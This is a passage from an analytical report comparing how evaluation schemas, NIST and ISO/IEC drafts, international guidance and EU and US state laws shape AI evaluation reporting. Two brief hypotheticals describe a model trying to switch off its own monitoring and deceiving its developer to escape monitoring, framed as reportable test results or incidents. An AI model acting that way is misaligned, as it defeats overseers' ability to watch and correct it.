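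Weak incentives are a more natural explanation. Sharing results saves money mainly for people who would otherwise have to repeat the tests. Batzner and colleagues' middle estimate for reproducing the whole collection is about $221,000. They assume 230,000 tests at $0.96 each, which covers 1,000 short questions per test and an extra 60% for a second model to grade the answers. The true figure could be far higher, since reasoning models and agents write much more than the 20 tokens per answer assumed here. But a large developer already has its own results and wouldn't save much by submitting them. These companies may also just not have got round to it, as the format is less than a year old.

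### Results that don't fit well

Batzner and colleagues say the schema works best for text-based tests of a single model. It only partly supports human preference ratings, groups of agents, and tests with images or sound.

The overall score on an image benchmark is easy to record, and the collection already has results from several visual benchmarks. Recording individual questions is harder, because each question's fingerprint is computed from the prompt and the correct answer. If the prompt contains only text, two questions that ask "How many people are there?" about different pictures and share the answer "three" would have the same fingerprint. Including the image in the calculation should fix this.

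Preference ratings raise a more basic problem, because only the differences between them have meaning. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, people choose the better of two models' answers, and a formula turns their votes into ratings. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated *d* points above another should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. A rating of 1,250 is of little use without the other models' ratings and some idea of who voted and when, so a record about one model needs to refer to the whole set of comparisons.

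Groups of agents don't fit the assumption that each run tests one model. A contributor to the July review asked how to record a system that passes tasks between several models, and was told this would have to wait until the schema became more modular.

Narrative safety findings are the hardest to fit into Every Eval Ever, which needs a number for each result. Suppose testers find that a model sometimes tries to switch off its own monitoring, and they spend three pages explaining why they think the risk is low. The schema can store "low", "medium" and "high" as 1, 2 and 3, but the reasoning would have to go in a free-form field or a separate document. The same is true of several items that reports should include under STREAM, such as the misuse scenario and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion.

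Officials who oversee dangerous AI capabilities may need the reasoning behind an evaluation result more than the score. A format useful to them would have to combine structured results with prose, as model reports already do. Shared identifiers could link each claim in the prose to the evaluation run that supports it. These requirements don't rule out a single format, but nobody in these projects has built this combination yet.

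### Whether a permissive format guarantees anything

A sceptic could say that Every Eval Ever fits everyone only because it requires so little. Contributors must name the harness, but they can enter "unknown" for both the name and the version. If a format accepts a bare score with almost no context, fitting 31 kinds of report into it doesn't prove that their authors could agree on anything important. One of the schema's contributors wrote in the July review that part of it "should be less flexible."

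The designers allow blanks on purpose. Reuel and colleagues call Evaluation Cards "a permissive reporting standard rather than a prescriptive checklist", and argue that a partly filled record is still structured and comparable. IBM Research says that allowing blanks keeps valuable data in the system. At the fill rates above, requiring the temperature would have excluded about three quarters of the average source's results. The designers also expect visible gaps to change behaviour. As Jan Batzner told IBM, "Once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift."

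The first part of this reply is convincing. Refusing incomplete records would only hide the problem in a collection of results that other people have already published. The prediction about behaviour is less certain. In June 2026, 96.5% of the entries in Evaluation Cards lacked at least one basic setting, and by November the figure was 78%. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the database had more than doubled in size and the list of settings had changed. In any case, developers can't have produced most of the complete entries. If 22% of entries are complete and only 8% are first-party, independent testers must have produced at least 14 of those 22 points.

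Blank fields would put more pressure on developers if readers knew why they were blank. The coalition's *Quickstart* treats every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made", which is unfair when a converter may have dropped the detail or the setting may not apply to the model. The schema could ask contributors to mark each important blank as withheld, not recorded, not applicable, or missing from the source. This would take little effort and exclude no one, and readers could much more easily tell secrecy from carelessness, at least where developers fill in the records themselves.

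## Standards bodies: how their documents accommodate different needs

Every Eval Ever can accept incomplete records because very little depends on whether they are complete. People who write standards have a harder choice, because a standard defines what counts as conforming, and a hospital or government department can require conformity in its contracts. Some developers can't or won't meet a strict definition, but a report that conforms to a loose one may be of little use to anyone. So far, AI standards have mostly used loose definitions.

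### Eight fields, one of them required

The draft most directly relevant to evaluation reports is NIST AI 300-1, by Amironesei and Dunietz, which NIST published in July 2026. It specifies a document's content but has no rules on how to run a test or encode the document. A conforming document can be a PDF, a web page or a JSON file, and its fields can hold free text, structured values or links.

The template for models has eight broad fields. The draft also includes a "default profile", a more detailed version that should suit many organisations.

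| Field | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
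| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

Only "required" affects conformity. A document that omits every recommended field still conforms.

Suppose company A publishes one line with its model's name, version and release date, and company B publishes 200 pages with 60 benchmark scores. Both documents conform to the base template because each identifies its model, but they have no test results in common because company A's has none. The other seven fields are optional, so 2⁷, or 128, sets of fields conform, and half of them leave out evaluation.

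Any information a developer does include in the template must appear in the field whose description it fits, at least as a link, and a field mustn't contain anything irrelevant. So company A couldn't put a benchmark score in its section on intended use, though it could publish the score in a separate blog post. Readers therefore know where in the template to look for test results, but the developer may not have included any.

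Amironesei and Dunietz say they made the template flexible because they expect people to use it in every context. Differing needs clearly weakened the common format here, but the parties didn't reject having one. Many organisations, most notably companies, told NIST that standard documentation would save time and effort for its writers and readers.

### How profiles work

A profile adapts the template to an industry, a type of model, a level of risk or a country. It can add fields and subfields and raise a field from optional to recommended or required, but it can't lower a field's status. In the draft's example, a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images would leave it optional.

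Suppose a group of hospitals writes a profile for the language models it buys. It might make these changes:

- Evaluation becomes required.
- A new subfield for the harness and its version is required.
- A new subfield for the temperature and length limit is required, with "fixed by the provider" as an acceptable answer.
- A new subfield for results by patient age is required only if the model gives advice to patients.

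A profile that always requires a subfield must also require the field that contains it. But the hospitals could leave evaluation optional, so that no developer has to publish a score, and require any developer that does report a result to state the harness and settings.

Because profiles can only add to the base template, one document can often satisfy several of them. If one profile requires 12 fields and another requires 10, with 7 in common, a single document with 15 fields conforms to both, while two separate documents would need 22 fields in total.

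This fails when one profile requires something that another forbids. The draft allows such conflicts, since a profile may specify information that a document must leave out. The hospitals might want an example question from every medical test, while a biosecurity agency's profile might ban example questions about pathogens. A report on a medical test about pathogens could not then conform to both profiles. The strong form of the claim requires this sort of conflict. But the conflict may be avoidable, because the hospitals could accept a link to a restricted file in place of the question.

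Profiles seem more likely to duplicate each other than to conflict outright. Anyone may write a profile, and the draft has no procedure for checking new profiles against old ones. One group could call a subfield "harness" and another "evaluation software". A program that reads both would need a table of equivalent names, so people would again have to write converters.

### What the default profile adds about tests

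The default model profile divides evaluation into 12 subfields. It recommends three in all cases: the methodology, the test datasets, and the metrics and results. It recommends another three only in some circumstances, such as when tests have revealed a limitation that users might not notice. Five are optional, including outside evaluations and the reliability of results, which includes confidence intervals. The last subfield, a label showing which intended use a result relates to, is required only if the developer reports results separately for several uses.

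A company selling access to a model doesn't have to report any tests. It can usually conform by identifying the model, describing it briefly, giving the document a version number and stating the licence terms.

None of the 12 subfields is specifically for the temperature, the length limit or the harness. A developer could report them under methodology but isn't asked to. The robustness subfield covers both deliberate attacks and changes in a model's input data, two meanings that the Center for Democracy & Technology had asked NIST to keep apart. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted NIST to drop algorithm types, model size and hyperparameters, but the draft keeps a place for all three without requiring them.

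The dataset profile is stricter than the model profile. If a dataset has a defined task, its documentation must describe how the data was tested for suitability to that task and give the results. The model profile has no equivalent rule, though knowing whether a model works is surely at least as important to a buyer as knowing whether a dataset does. This may be because a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to say which tests to require, or because companies are more protective of their models. The draft doesn't explain the difference, but it's hard to attribute it to readers' needs.

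Even the stricter rules allow exceptions. A developer documenting its model's training or test data should follow the dataset profile, but it may skip requirements if it doesn't have the information or can't reveal it.

### From a NIST draft to an international standard

NIST AI 300-1 is a "zero draft", a proposal that NIST writes before a standards body formally starts work. NIST announced the zero drafts project in March 2025, after people had asked for AI standards that were both quicker and open to more kinds of expertise, which is difficult to achieve at once. That September it published an outline of this draft, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025). In it, NIST explained that recommending fields is difficult before discussing who wants the documentation and why, so it planned to write more of a general guide than a detailed study of each field.

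The planned route from here has several steps:

1. NIST revises the draft using comments from the public.
2. It submits the result to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
3. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose it to SC 42, the AI subcommittee shared by ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards organisations.
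4. If SC 42 accepts the project, national delegations negotiate the text.

The first public draft came out 16 months after the project's launch, and the formal process hasn't begun. NIST expects to be only one of many participants in both committees and doesn't plan to maintain the document afterwards. SC 42 could therefore make evaluation a required field or leave it optional permanently.

National rivalry may also affect the outcome. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's page about its renamed AI centre, lists among the centre's tasks working with NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI [super intelligence] standards". Other countries' delegates may have reasons to resist an American draft that have little to do with which reporting fields it contains.

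### NIST's guides to testing

NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, deals with method and to some extent content. It covers only automated benchmark tests of language models and AI agents. NIST's AI centre wrote it for technical staff at organisations that run such tests, drawing on its experience of evaluating advanced models with US companies. NIST says the draft follows the order of the work, from choosing objectives and benchmarks to running the tests and then analysing and reporting the results.

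The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its guidance partly on this draft, and took three principles for designing a test from it. A test should allow comparison between models, reflect the conditions in which people will use the model, and keep costs under control. These principles can conflict. For example, a bank that tests a chatbot with its own customers' questions gets a realistic result but can't compare it with anyone else's. The report then has to state which choice the tester made and why, so the Network wants testers to record the purpose of every evaluation. It also wants them to record how they combined scores from repeated attempts.

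When NIST sought comments on 800-2, one of its questions was which practices are established and which are only emerging, a sign that measurement is still immature. In the outline for a second zero draft, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, NIST similarly explained that it was leaving out detailed methods because AI is developing rapidly and testing methods are in flux. TechNet (2025), an association of technology company executives, welcomed the decision not to mandate methods, though its members may have liked it because a general framework also leaves them free to choose their own tests.

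The third document, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), goes furthest towards customisation. It describes a four-stage method for turning an organisation's objectives into its own assessment. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the framework as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests."

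The name "TEVV-Athlon" is a little misleading because each organisation chooses its own events, whereas decathletes all compete in the same ten and a fixed table converts their results into points. A hospital might test how its model answers worried patients, and a bank might test whether its model reveals account details. Both would have followed the framework, but nobody could rank the two models from the results. The hospital and the bank could still describe their tests in the same terms, which would make their reports easier to read.

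NIST doesn't seem to have revised or finalised 300-1, 800-2 or 200-2 by early December 2026, although the evidence is patchy. Comments closed in September for 300-1, March for 800-2 and October for 200-2, and NIST said the next version of 300-1 might be the final one. In July the International Network was still linking to the first draft of 800-2. NIST's December copy of the AI centre's news list has no final version of 800-2, but it doesn't show the January draft either.

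The centre has also started on another type of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's ability to do something compared with the tools they already have. Separate guides make sense for tests that differ this much, but unless their authors coordinate, each guide may have its own list of things to report.

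### ISO, IEC and their European counterparts

SC 42 has already published one document on testing AI, TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification that adapts an existing series of testing standards to AI. It prescribes a method only in general terms. The tester identifies a system's risks and chooses kinds of test to suit them, so a medical device and a music recommender would get different tests. Two testers can both follow the specification and still produce results that are not comparable.

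Singapore has proposed a more ambitious standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would cover benchmarks and red-team tests of generative AI. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), the goal is to make results easier to reproduce and compare across organisations and countries. SC 42 considered the proposal at a meeting in Singapore in April 2026, with more than 250 experts and over 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China. International standards usually take several years of review and voting.

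It's not clear how far 42119-8 would specify the details of a test. MLCommons, a non-profit benchmark consortium that is helping to write the standard, says it is about what makes a benchmark useful. Rules for building good benchmarks wouldn't have settled the argument over LLaMA 65B, which was about how answers were marked. To settle it, a standard would have to choose one marking rule, or at least require testers to name theirs.

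MLCommons has a stake in these documents. It reports that TS 42119-2 and a related standard, 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, and it is contributing to guidance on how organisations can use benchmarks in managing AI. It also quotes the saying that "standards are made by those in the room." Singapore's proposal likewise builds on the country's own testing tools. These interests give the participants something to argue about besides what readers need, though they don't make either contribution bad, and people who have run many tests are the obvious ones to consult.

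TR 42106 (ISO/IEC, 2026), a 21-page technical report published in July, examines whether "differentiated benchmarking" is feasible. In this approach, the benchmark for a quality depends on how complex a system is and where people use it. Because the report is still examining feasibility, it comes well before any standard. If the approach works, a hospital and a game studio could use a common scale with several grades. Both would report accuracy, for example, but the hospital would need a higher grade.

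Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint AI committee called JTC 21, made up of delegates from national standards bodies. Its main job is to write standards that companies can follow to show that high-risk AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act. These standards cover both content and method, including record-keeping, accuracy and risk management. Such a standard can't leave everything optional, because following it is supposed to make a company compliant with the law. Most of the work concerns systems for particular high-risk uses, such as hiring, so it has less to do with the reports that developers issue for general-purpose models.

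### Advice from government testing institutes

The International Network's first guidance of this kind, published in July 2026, is for independent testers and is mostly about method. The Network's members discussed good practice with companies and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025. They met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside industry leaders and civil society groups (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). NIST noted that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected much of its own centre's work, including the draft of 800-2. The similarity between the guidance and 800-2 is therefore weaker evidence of international agreement than it looks.

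Some of the advice could make scores harder to compare. If testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. If a benchmark has no ready-made division, testers should make and document their own. Suppose two testers each set aside a random 250 questions from a benchmark of 1,000. On average, only about 60 questions will be in both sets. Each tester's result is sounder than before, but they have mostly given the model different questions. The problem here is a lack of coordination, and a published, shared division would solve it.

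Canada's contribution to the Network's series of posts, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is about content. (ISED is the country's innovation and industry department.) The department accepts that developers, governments and independent researchers have different interests and different habits of disclosure, but it proposes one minimum list for all of them. Most of that list has a place in the default model profile of 300-1:

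| Canada's minimum | Nearest place in NIST's default profile | Status there |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test and the use it applies to | Intended use evaluated | Required only if results cover several uses separately |
| What the tester measured, and how | Evaluation methodology | Recommended |
| Model tested, and its settings | Identification, but no field for test settings | Identification required |
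| Limitations and statistical uncertainty | Performance limitations; reliability of results | Recommended in some cases; optional |
| Conflicts of interest | Third-party evaluation | Optional |

The two lists mostly agree on what a good report contains, but they differ on how much of it a report can leave out. Neither list is binding.

Canada wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. These figures match a standard formula, the Wilson interval. For a score *p* on *n* questions, its limits are

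(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Anyone who knows the score and the number of questions can calculate the interval, so reporting it takes the developer almost no work and reveals no secrets. Following the Network's advice on tuning makes the score less precise. If a tester keeps only 25 of the 100 questions for the final run and the model gets 21 right, the interval widens to between 65% and 94%.

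The Canadian post also discusses what to withhold from three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers of the tested system. Developers may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it. However, they might train on test questions, deliberately or not, and ISED thinks this risk would fall substantially only if a large proportion of the questions were withheld. Independent testers therefore have reason to withhold some information from developers, as developers do from them.

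A researcher who wants to repeat a test exactly needs the questions, but the tester can't publish them without eventually ruining the test. The department's answer is to describe how the testers made and checked the questions, and to leave the unpublished ones with impartial institutions. A single report format can record all of this, but the researcher still wouldn't get the questions from the report.

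### Have the differences been reconciled?

None of these documents sets an encoding:

| Document | Mainly sets | Stage | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 300-1 | Content | Draft | Whether to report any test |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Method, some content | Draft | Whether to adopt its practices |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Method | Draft | Which tests to combine |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Method | Published | Which tests suit the risks |
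| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Method | Proposed | Undecided |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Method | Published | Whether to grade benchmarks at all |
| International Network's guidance | Method, some content | Published | How strictly to fix prompts |
| Canada's advice | Content | Published | What to withhold, and from whom |

Standards bodies have mostly worked on evaluation methods, where needs conflict most, and have dealt with the conflict by telling people how to choose a test. They have neglected encoding, where needs conflict least, which suggests that differing needs are not the main obstacle to a shared format. They probably neglected it because standards committees write for people, while file formats have usually come from programmers, who can change them without a vote.

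300-1 arguably does reconcile the parties. It gives them one set of headings and a rule about what goes under each. A reader who knows the template can see at once if a document has no evaluation section, and each industry can add what it needs without changing the common part. Farrell and Simcoe describe committees escaping deadlock in much the same way. The overlap between the Canadian and American lists suggests that the headings are roughly right.

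The case against this approach is that the agreed part is so small. In the ten-organisation model, a shared core was worthwhile because it provided most of the benefit of a common format. The base template in 300-1 requires only the model's identity, which is not much use without a result. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that some readers would benefit from information that the developer would prefer to protect, and they advise organisations to make such trade-offs according to their own context and objectives. In practice, this leaves the decision to the developer, who has the most to gain from omitting the information.

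The second reading fits the evidence on content better. The draft specifies where to put test results but leaves the harder question, whether anybody must publish them, to profiles that other people may or may not write. Differing needs justify some of this, since a template for every kind of model can't require a score on a chatbot test. But the draft could still require anyone who reports a score to name the harness and the settings, with "not applicable" as a permitted answer, because it already uses conditional rules for licences and version numbers.

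Standards bodies have made little attempt yet to reconcile different needs on evaluation methods, which NIST explains by saying that the methods are still changing too quickly. That reason should weaken with time, at least for simple benchmarks. The optional fields won't become compulsory by themselves, but making them compulsory wouldn't require a new standard because, as Amironesei and Dunietz point out, a certification scheme can require any field that a profile only recommends.

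## Laws and regulatory codes: how far their reporting demands differ

Governments can make companies fill in a reporting template, while standards bodies can only offer one. By December 2026, the EU and three US states had laws requiring developers to report on the risks of their most advanced models. These governments have different powers and concerns, so if differing needs prevent a shared format, we would expect their laws to require quite different reports.

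### The EU's form and its confidential report

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Developers of models already on the market have until 2027 to comply, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

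The Act describes these duties only broadly, so a separate Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced in 2025 that it wouldn't sign. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way.

The Code includes two documents for developers to fill in. The first, the Model Documentation Form, applies to all general-purpose models. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a user-friendly way to record what Article 53 of the Act requires. The form mostly covers how the developer built the model. It marks each item as meant for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. These companies receive their items without asking, while the regulators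 have to request theirs. The Business Software Alliance wanted separate tiers of information for different readers, and the form provides something similar within one document.

The second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, applies only to the most advanced models. Developers must give it to the AI Office before they put the model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires the report to include the results of every evaluation relevant to the model's major risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The report must also describe how the testers ran and scored each evaluation, how they got the model to perform at its best, and how the model compares with the human baseline, if one exists. The developer must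 also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

These requirements cover several details, such as example questions, that Reed and colleagues found missing from the model reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three companies have signed the Code, agreeing to give such details to a regulator in private. That is consistent with the idea that confidentiality keeps some details out of public documents. It is not conclusive, because a binding law backs the Code and outsiders can't see how fully the companies answer.

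### Three states with nearly the same text

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that releases one must publish a transparency report with seven items, none of which is a test result: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

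Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps taken under their own safety frameworks. Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

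The opening section of SB 53 calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law provides no reporting form. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted while considering the bill that it set no particular standards for the disclosures.

New York passed a rather different bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened a veto, and a compromise replaced much of the bill's text with California's. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

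The New York State Senate's amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same seven items and four summaries almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' transparency reports identical. New York prescribes a form for a separate disclosure statement, but the statement's listed contents are the developer's owners, addresses and contacts.

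Illinois followed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the law's starting date, with some duties beginning a year later. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, has the same seven items and four summaries. But it also requires the summaries to be in "a machine-readable format", so that others can verify claims about a model more easily. The bill doesn't define the term, so a paragraph of prose wrapped in JSON might qualify, though it would do little to help readers compare scores.

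Lawyers disagree about whether the states' laws are converging. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. The laws require similar transparency reports, but the duties around those reports differ. Of the three states, for example, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit.

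This similarity is only modest evidence that the three governments need the same information. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that stricter bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Drafts in both California and New York would have required outside evaluation or auditing, but legislators removed the requirement, in New York after fierce opposition. The common text therefore reflects what companies would accept as well as what officials wanted to know. CSIS also found that many experts, companies and civil society groups worked on several of these laws and codes, including the EU's.

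### One biological-risk test under four sets of rules

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it in the EU and all three states after all the legal duties have taken effect. Before release, the company gives the model 200 questions about faulty virology procedures. The model answers 90 (45%) correctly, while human specialists average 30%. An outside laboratory checks the marking. The company adds filters and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable.

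The table shows what the company must report about this test. The Illinois column follows the engrossed bill.

| Information | EU Model Report | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the risk assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results | Yes, in full | Summary | Summary |
| Role of outside evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety steps taken | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How testers ran and scored the test | Yes | No | No |
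| How they drew out the model's best performance | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison with human specialists, if there is one | Yes | No | No |
| Random samples of inputs and outputs | Yes | No | No |
| Why the risk is acceptable, and when that would change | Yes | No | No |
| Machine-readable summary | No | No | Yes |
| Quarterly summary of risks from the company's own use of the model | No | Yes | Yes |

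All four sets of rules require four of the 11 items. Only the EU requires another five, only Illinois requires the machine-readable summary, and the three states, but not the EU, require the quarterly summary. Dividing the information into finer fields would change the count and probably raise the EU's share, because the EU's rules contain most of the detail.

One sentence could meet the requirements of California's SB 53: "The model scored 45% on a virology test, an outside laboratory checked the marking, and we have added filters." Readers couldn't tell whether 45% is alarming, because the law doesn't require the report to include specialists' scores on the same test. Even a report as thin as Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably satisfy the law's requirement for a summary of results.

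In all three states, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. To judge whether the virology result matters under the law, an official would therefore want to know how well people do with a search engine, but none of the states requires the company to report this.

None of the four lists includes the temperature, length limit or harness by name. The EU's requirement to describe how testers ran the evaluation should cover them, but a summary for the states could leave them out.

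The G7's Hiroshima process offers a voluntary alternative. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the process's reporting framework in February 2025. It is a questionnaire about how an organisation identifies and manages AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The imaginary company could describe its approach to biological testing there without mentioning this model or its 45%, so although the questionnaire is standardised, the answers are hardly evaluation reports.

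### Who sees the result

The four sets of rules differ at least as much in who reads a document as in what it contains:

| Document | Reader | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | AI Office | Only what national security law stops it from sharing |
| Public summary of the EU report | Anyone | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
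| State transparency reports | Anyone | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| Quarterly summaries | A state agency | Most of the detail, since only a summary is due |
| Illinois audit report | Anyone, in redacted form | The same things as in a transparency report |

Signatories to the EU code publish a summary only if, and only to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

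The states require a developer that redacts information to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why the redaction was necessary. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years. The explanation is useful because it lets readers distinguish information withheld deliberately from information left out by mistake. But the rule covers only redactions from documents the law requires. If a company never wrote down how it prompted the model, it has nothing to redact and doesn't have to explain why that information is missing.

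Illinois's auditors can see the unredacted documents, under restrictions such as reading them on the company's premises. They check whether the developer followed the law and its own safety framework, but they don't have to rerun the virology test, so the audit may reveal little about whether the 45% figure is correct.

### Real conflicts and ordinary differences

Most of these differences don't stop one document from satisfying everyone, because the company can follow the strictest rule. If one law requires a report before release and another by the day of release, a report issued before release meets both. CSIS reports that the EU requires companies to keep records for ten years, while the US rules generally require five years beyond the life of the model, so a company can keep its records for whichever period is longer.

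Deadlines for reporting accidents work the same way. California allows 15 days, New York 72 hours, and the EU between two and 15 days depending on the harm. A developer that reports everything within two days meets all of these, though both states also require it to alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. (There is a neat boundary here between incidents and evaluations. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and this greatly increases the danger, the states count it as an incident. If it does so in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, it's an evaluation result.)

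The rules also differ in which models and risks they cover. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that put three models above the higher threshold in May 2026 and around 15 between the two. Outsiders can only estimate the number of operations for many models, so the true counts may be larger. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation, which the states leave out, so a test of whether a model can manipulate voters belongs only in the EU report. These differences make some reports longer or unnecessary, but they don't make any field contradict another.

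The need for secrecy comes closer to creating a real conflict. The AI Office must receive samples from the virology test, but publishing them could help an attacker, so the company can't give the AI Office and the public the same unaltered document. However, none of the three states requires developers to publish samples, and all three allow redactions for public safety. The company can therefore use one format for both, writing the full report for the AI Office and publishing it with the dangerous parts removed.

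A conflict between US national security rules and EU reporting requirements would be harder to resolve. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models closed to people who aren't US citizens. If a similar order covered test results, a developer couldn't lawfully send them to the EU's AI Office. The Code allows redactions that national security law requires, so the developer would still comply, but the AI Office would lack information it needs. Changing the report format wouldn't help, because the order would apply whatever the format.

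This comparison gives little support to the strong form of the claim, because no item relevant to the virology test is required under one set of rules and forbidden under another. It gives more support to the weak form, because a common report would need restricted fields and some fields that apply only to large companies or only in Europe.

### Whether one filing counts elsewhere

None of these laws accepts a report simply because a developer filed it with another state or with the EU, but they do accept the same contents. All three states allow a developer to put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, so one public document can meet all three transparency requirements. In Illinois, though, a company that publishes only a PDF may need to add a data file. Under the state's engrossed bill, a system card satisfies the rules on content, but the rule on machine-readable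 summaries is in a separate paragraph.

The states have gone further in accepting federal rules, mainly for incident reporting. California can designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as its own, and developers may then follow that instead. New York has nearly the same provision but requires copies of the reports. Illinois's version could exempt a developer from the whole act, but only if the federal rules also require comparable independent audits.

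So far the states have little to designate. A federal order in June 2026 created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, according to CSIS. Two drafts in Congress would go much further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft seems to have become law by early December 2026, so the state laws still stand.

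### What developers have filed

It is hard to know how developers are responding, because the most detailed filings are confidential. The EU's Model Reports go to the AI Office. California's quarterly summaries go to its Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. That office must publish its first annual report by January 2027, but the report will contain only anonymised, combined information about incidents. New York and Illinois have no filings yet because their laws haven't taken effect.

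Outsiders can therefore judge mainly the public model reports, and most of the systematic evidence about these predates SB 53. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found a great deal of agreement between companies' published safety frameworks and the EU's Code, so companies had described similar plans. But the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for 2025, which CSIS also cites, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

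Responses under the voluntary Hiroshima framework are easier to check because the OECD publishes them. About 20 organisations responded in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. This suggests that large developers will fill in a common questionnaire about their procedures if they can answer in prose, but it doesn't show that they would be as willing to fill in a table of scores and settings.

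### Whether a law should prescribe the form

The California and New York legislatures both found that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent enough across the industry, which is part of the case for a prescribed form. Yet the laws they then passed let each developer choose how to summarise its results. An official who wants to compare five companies' virology tests must still search five long documents, and may find that only two give a human baseline. With a prescribed form, the official would find the baseline in the same place in each report, or see that it was missing.

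A compulsory form would also avoid the economic problem that readers benefit most from a common format but have no say when developers choose one.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. European legislators had a similar reason for leaving the details to a code. CSIS explains that generative AI was very new when they wrote the Act.

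The Virology Capabilities Test shows why this worry is reasonable. The version OpenAI reported did not show o3's improvement over o1. If a law in early 2025 had required that version, officials would have kept receiving the misleading number until the law changed.

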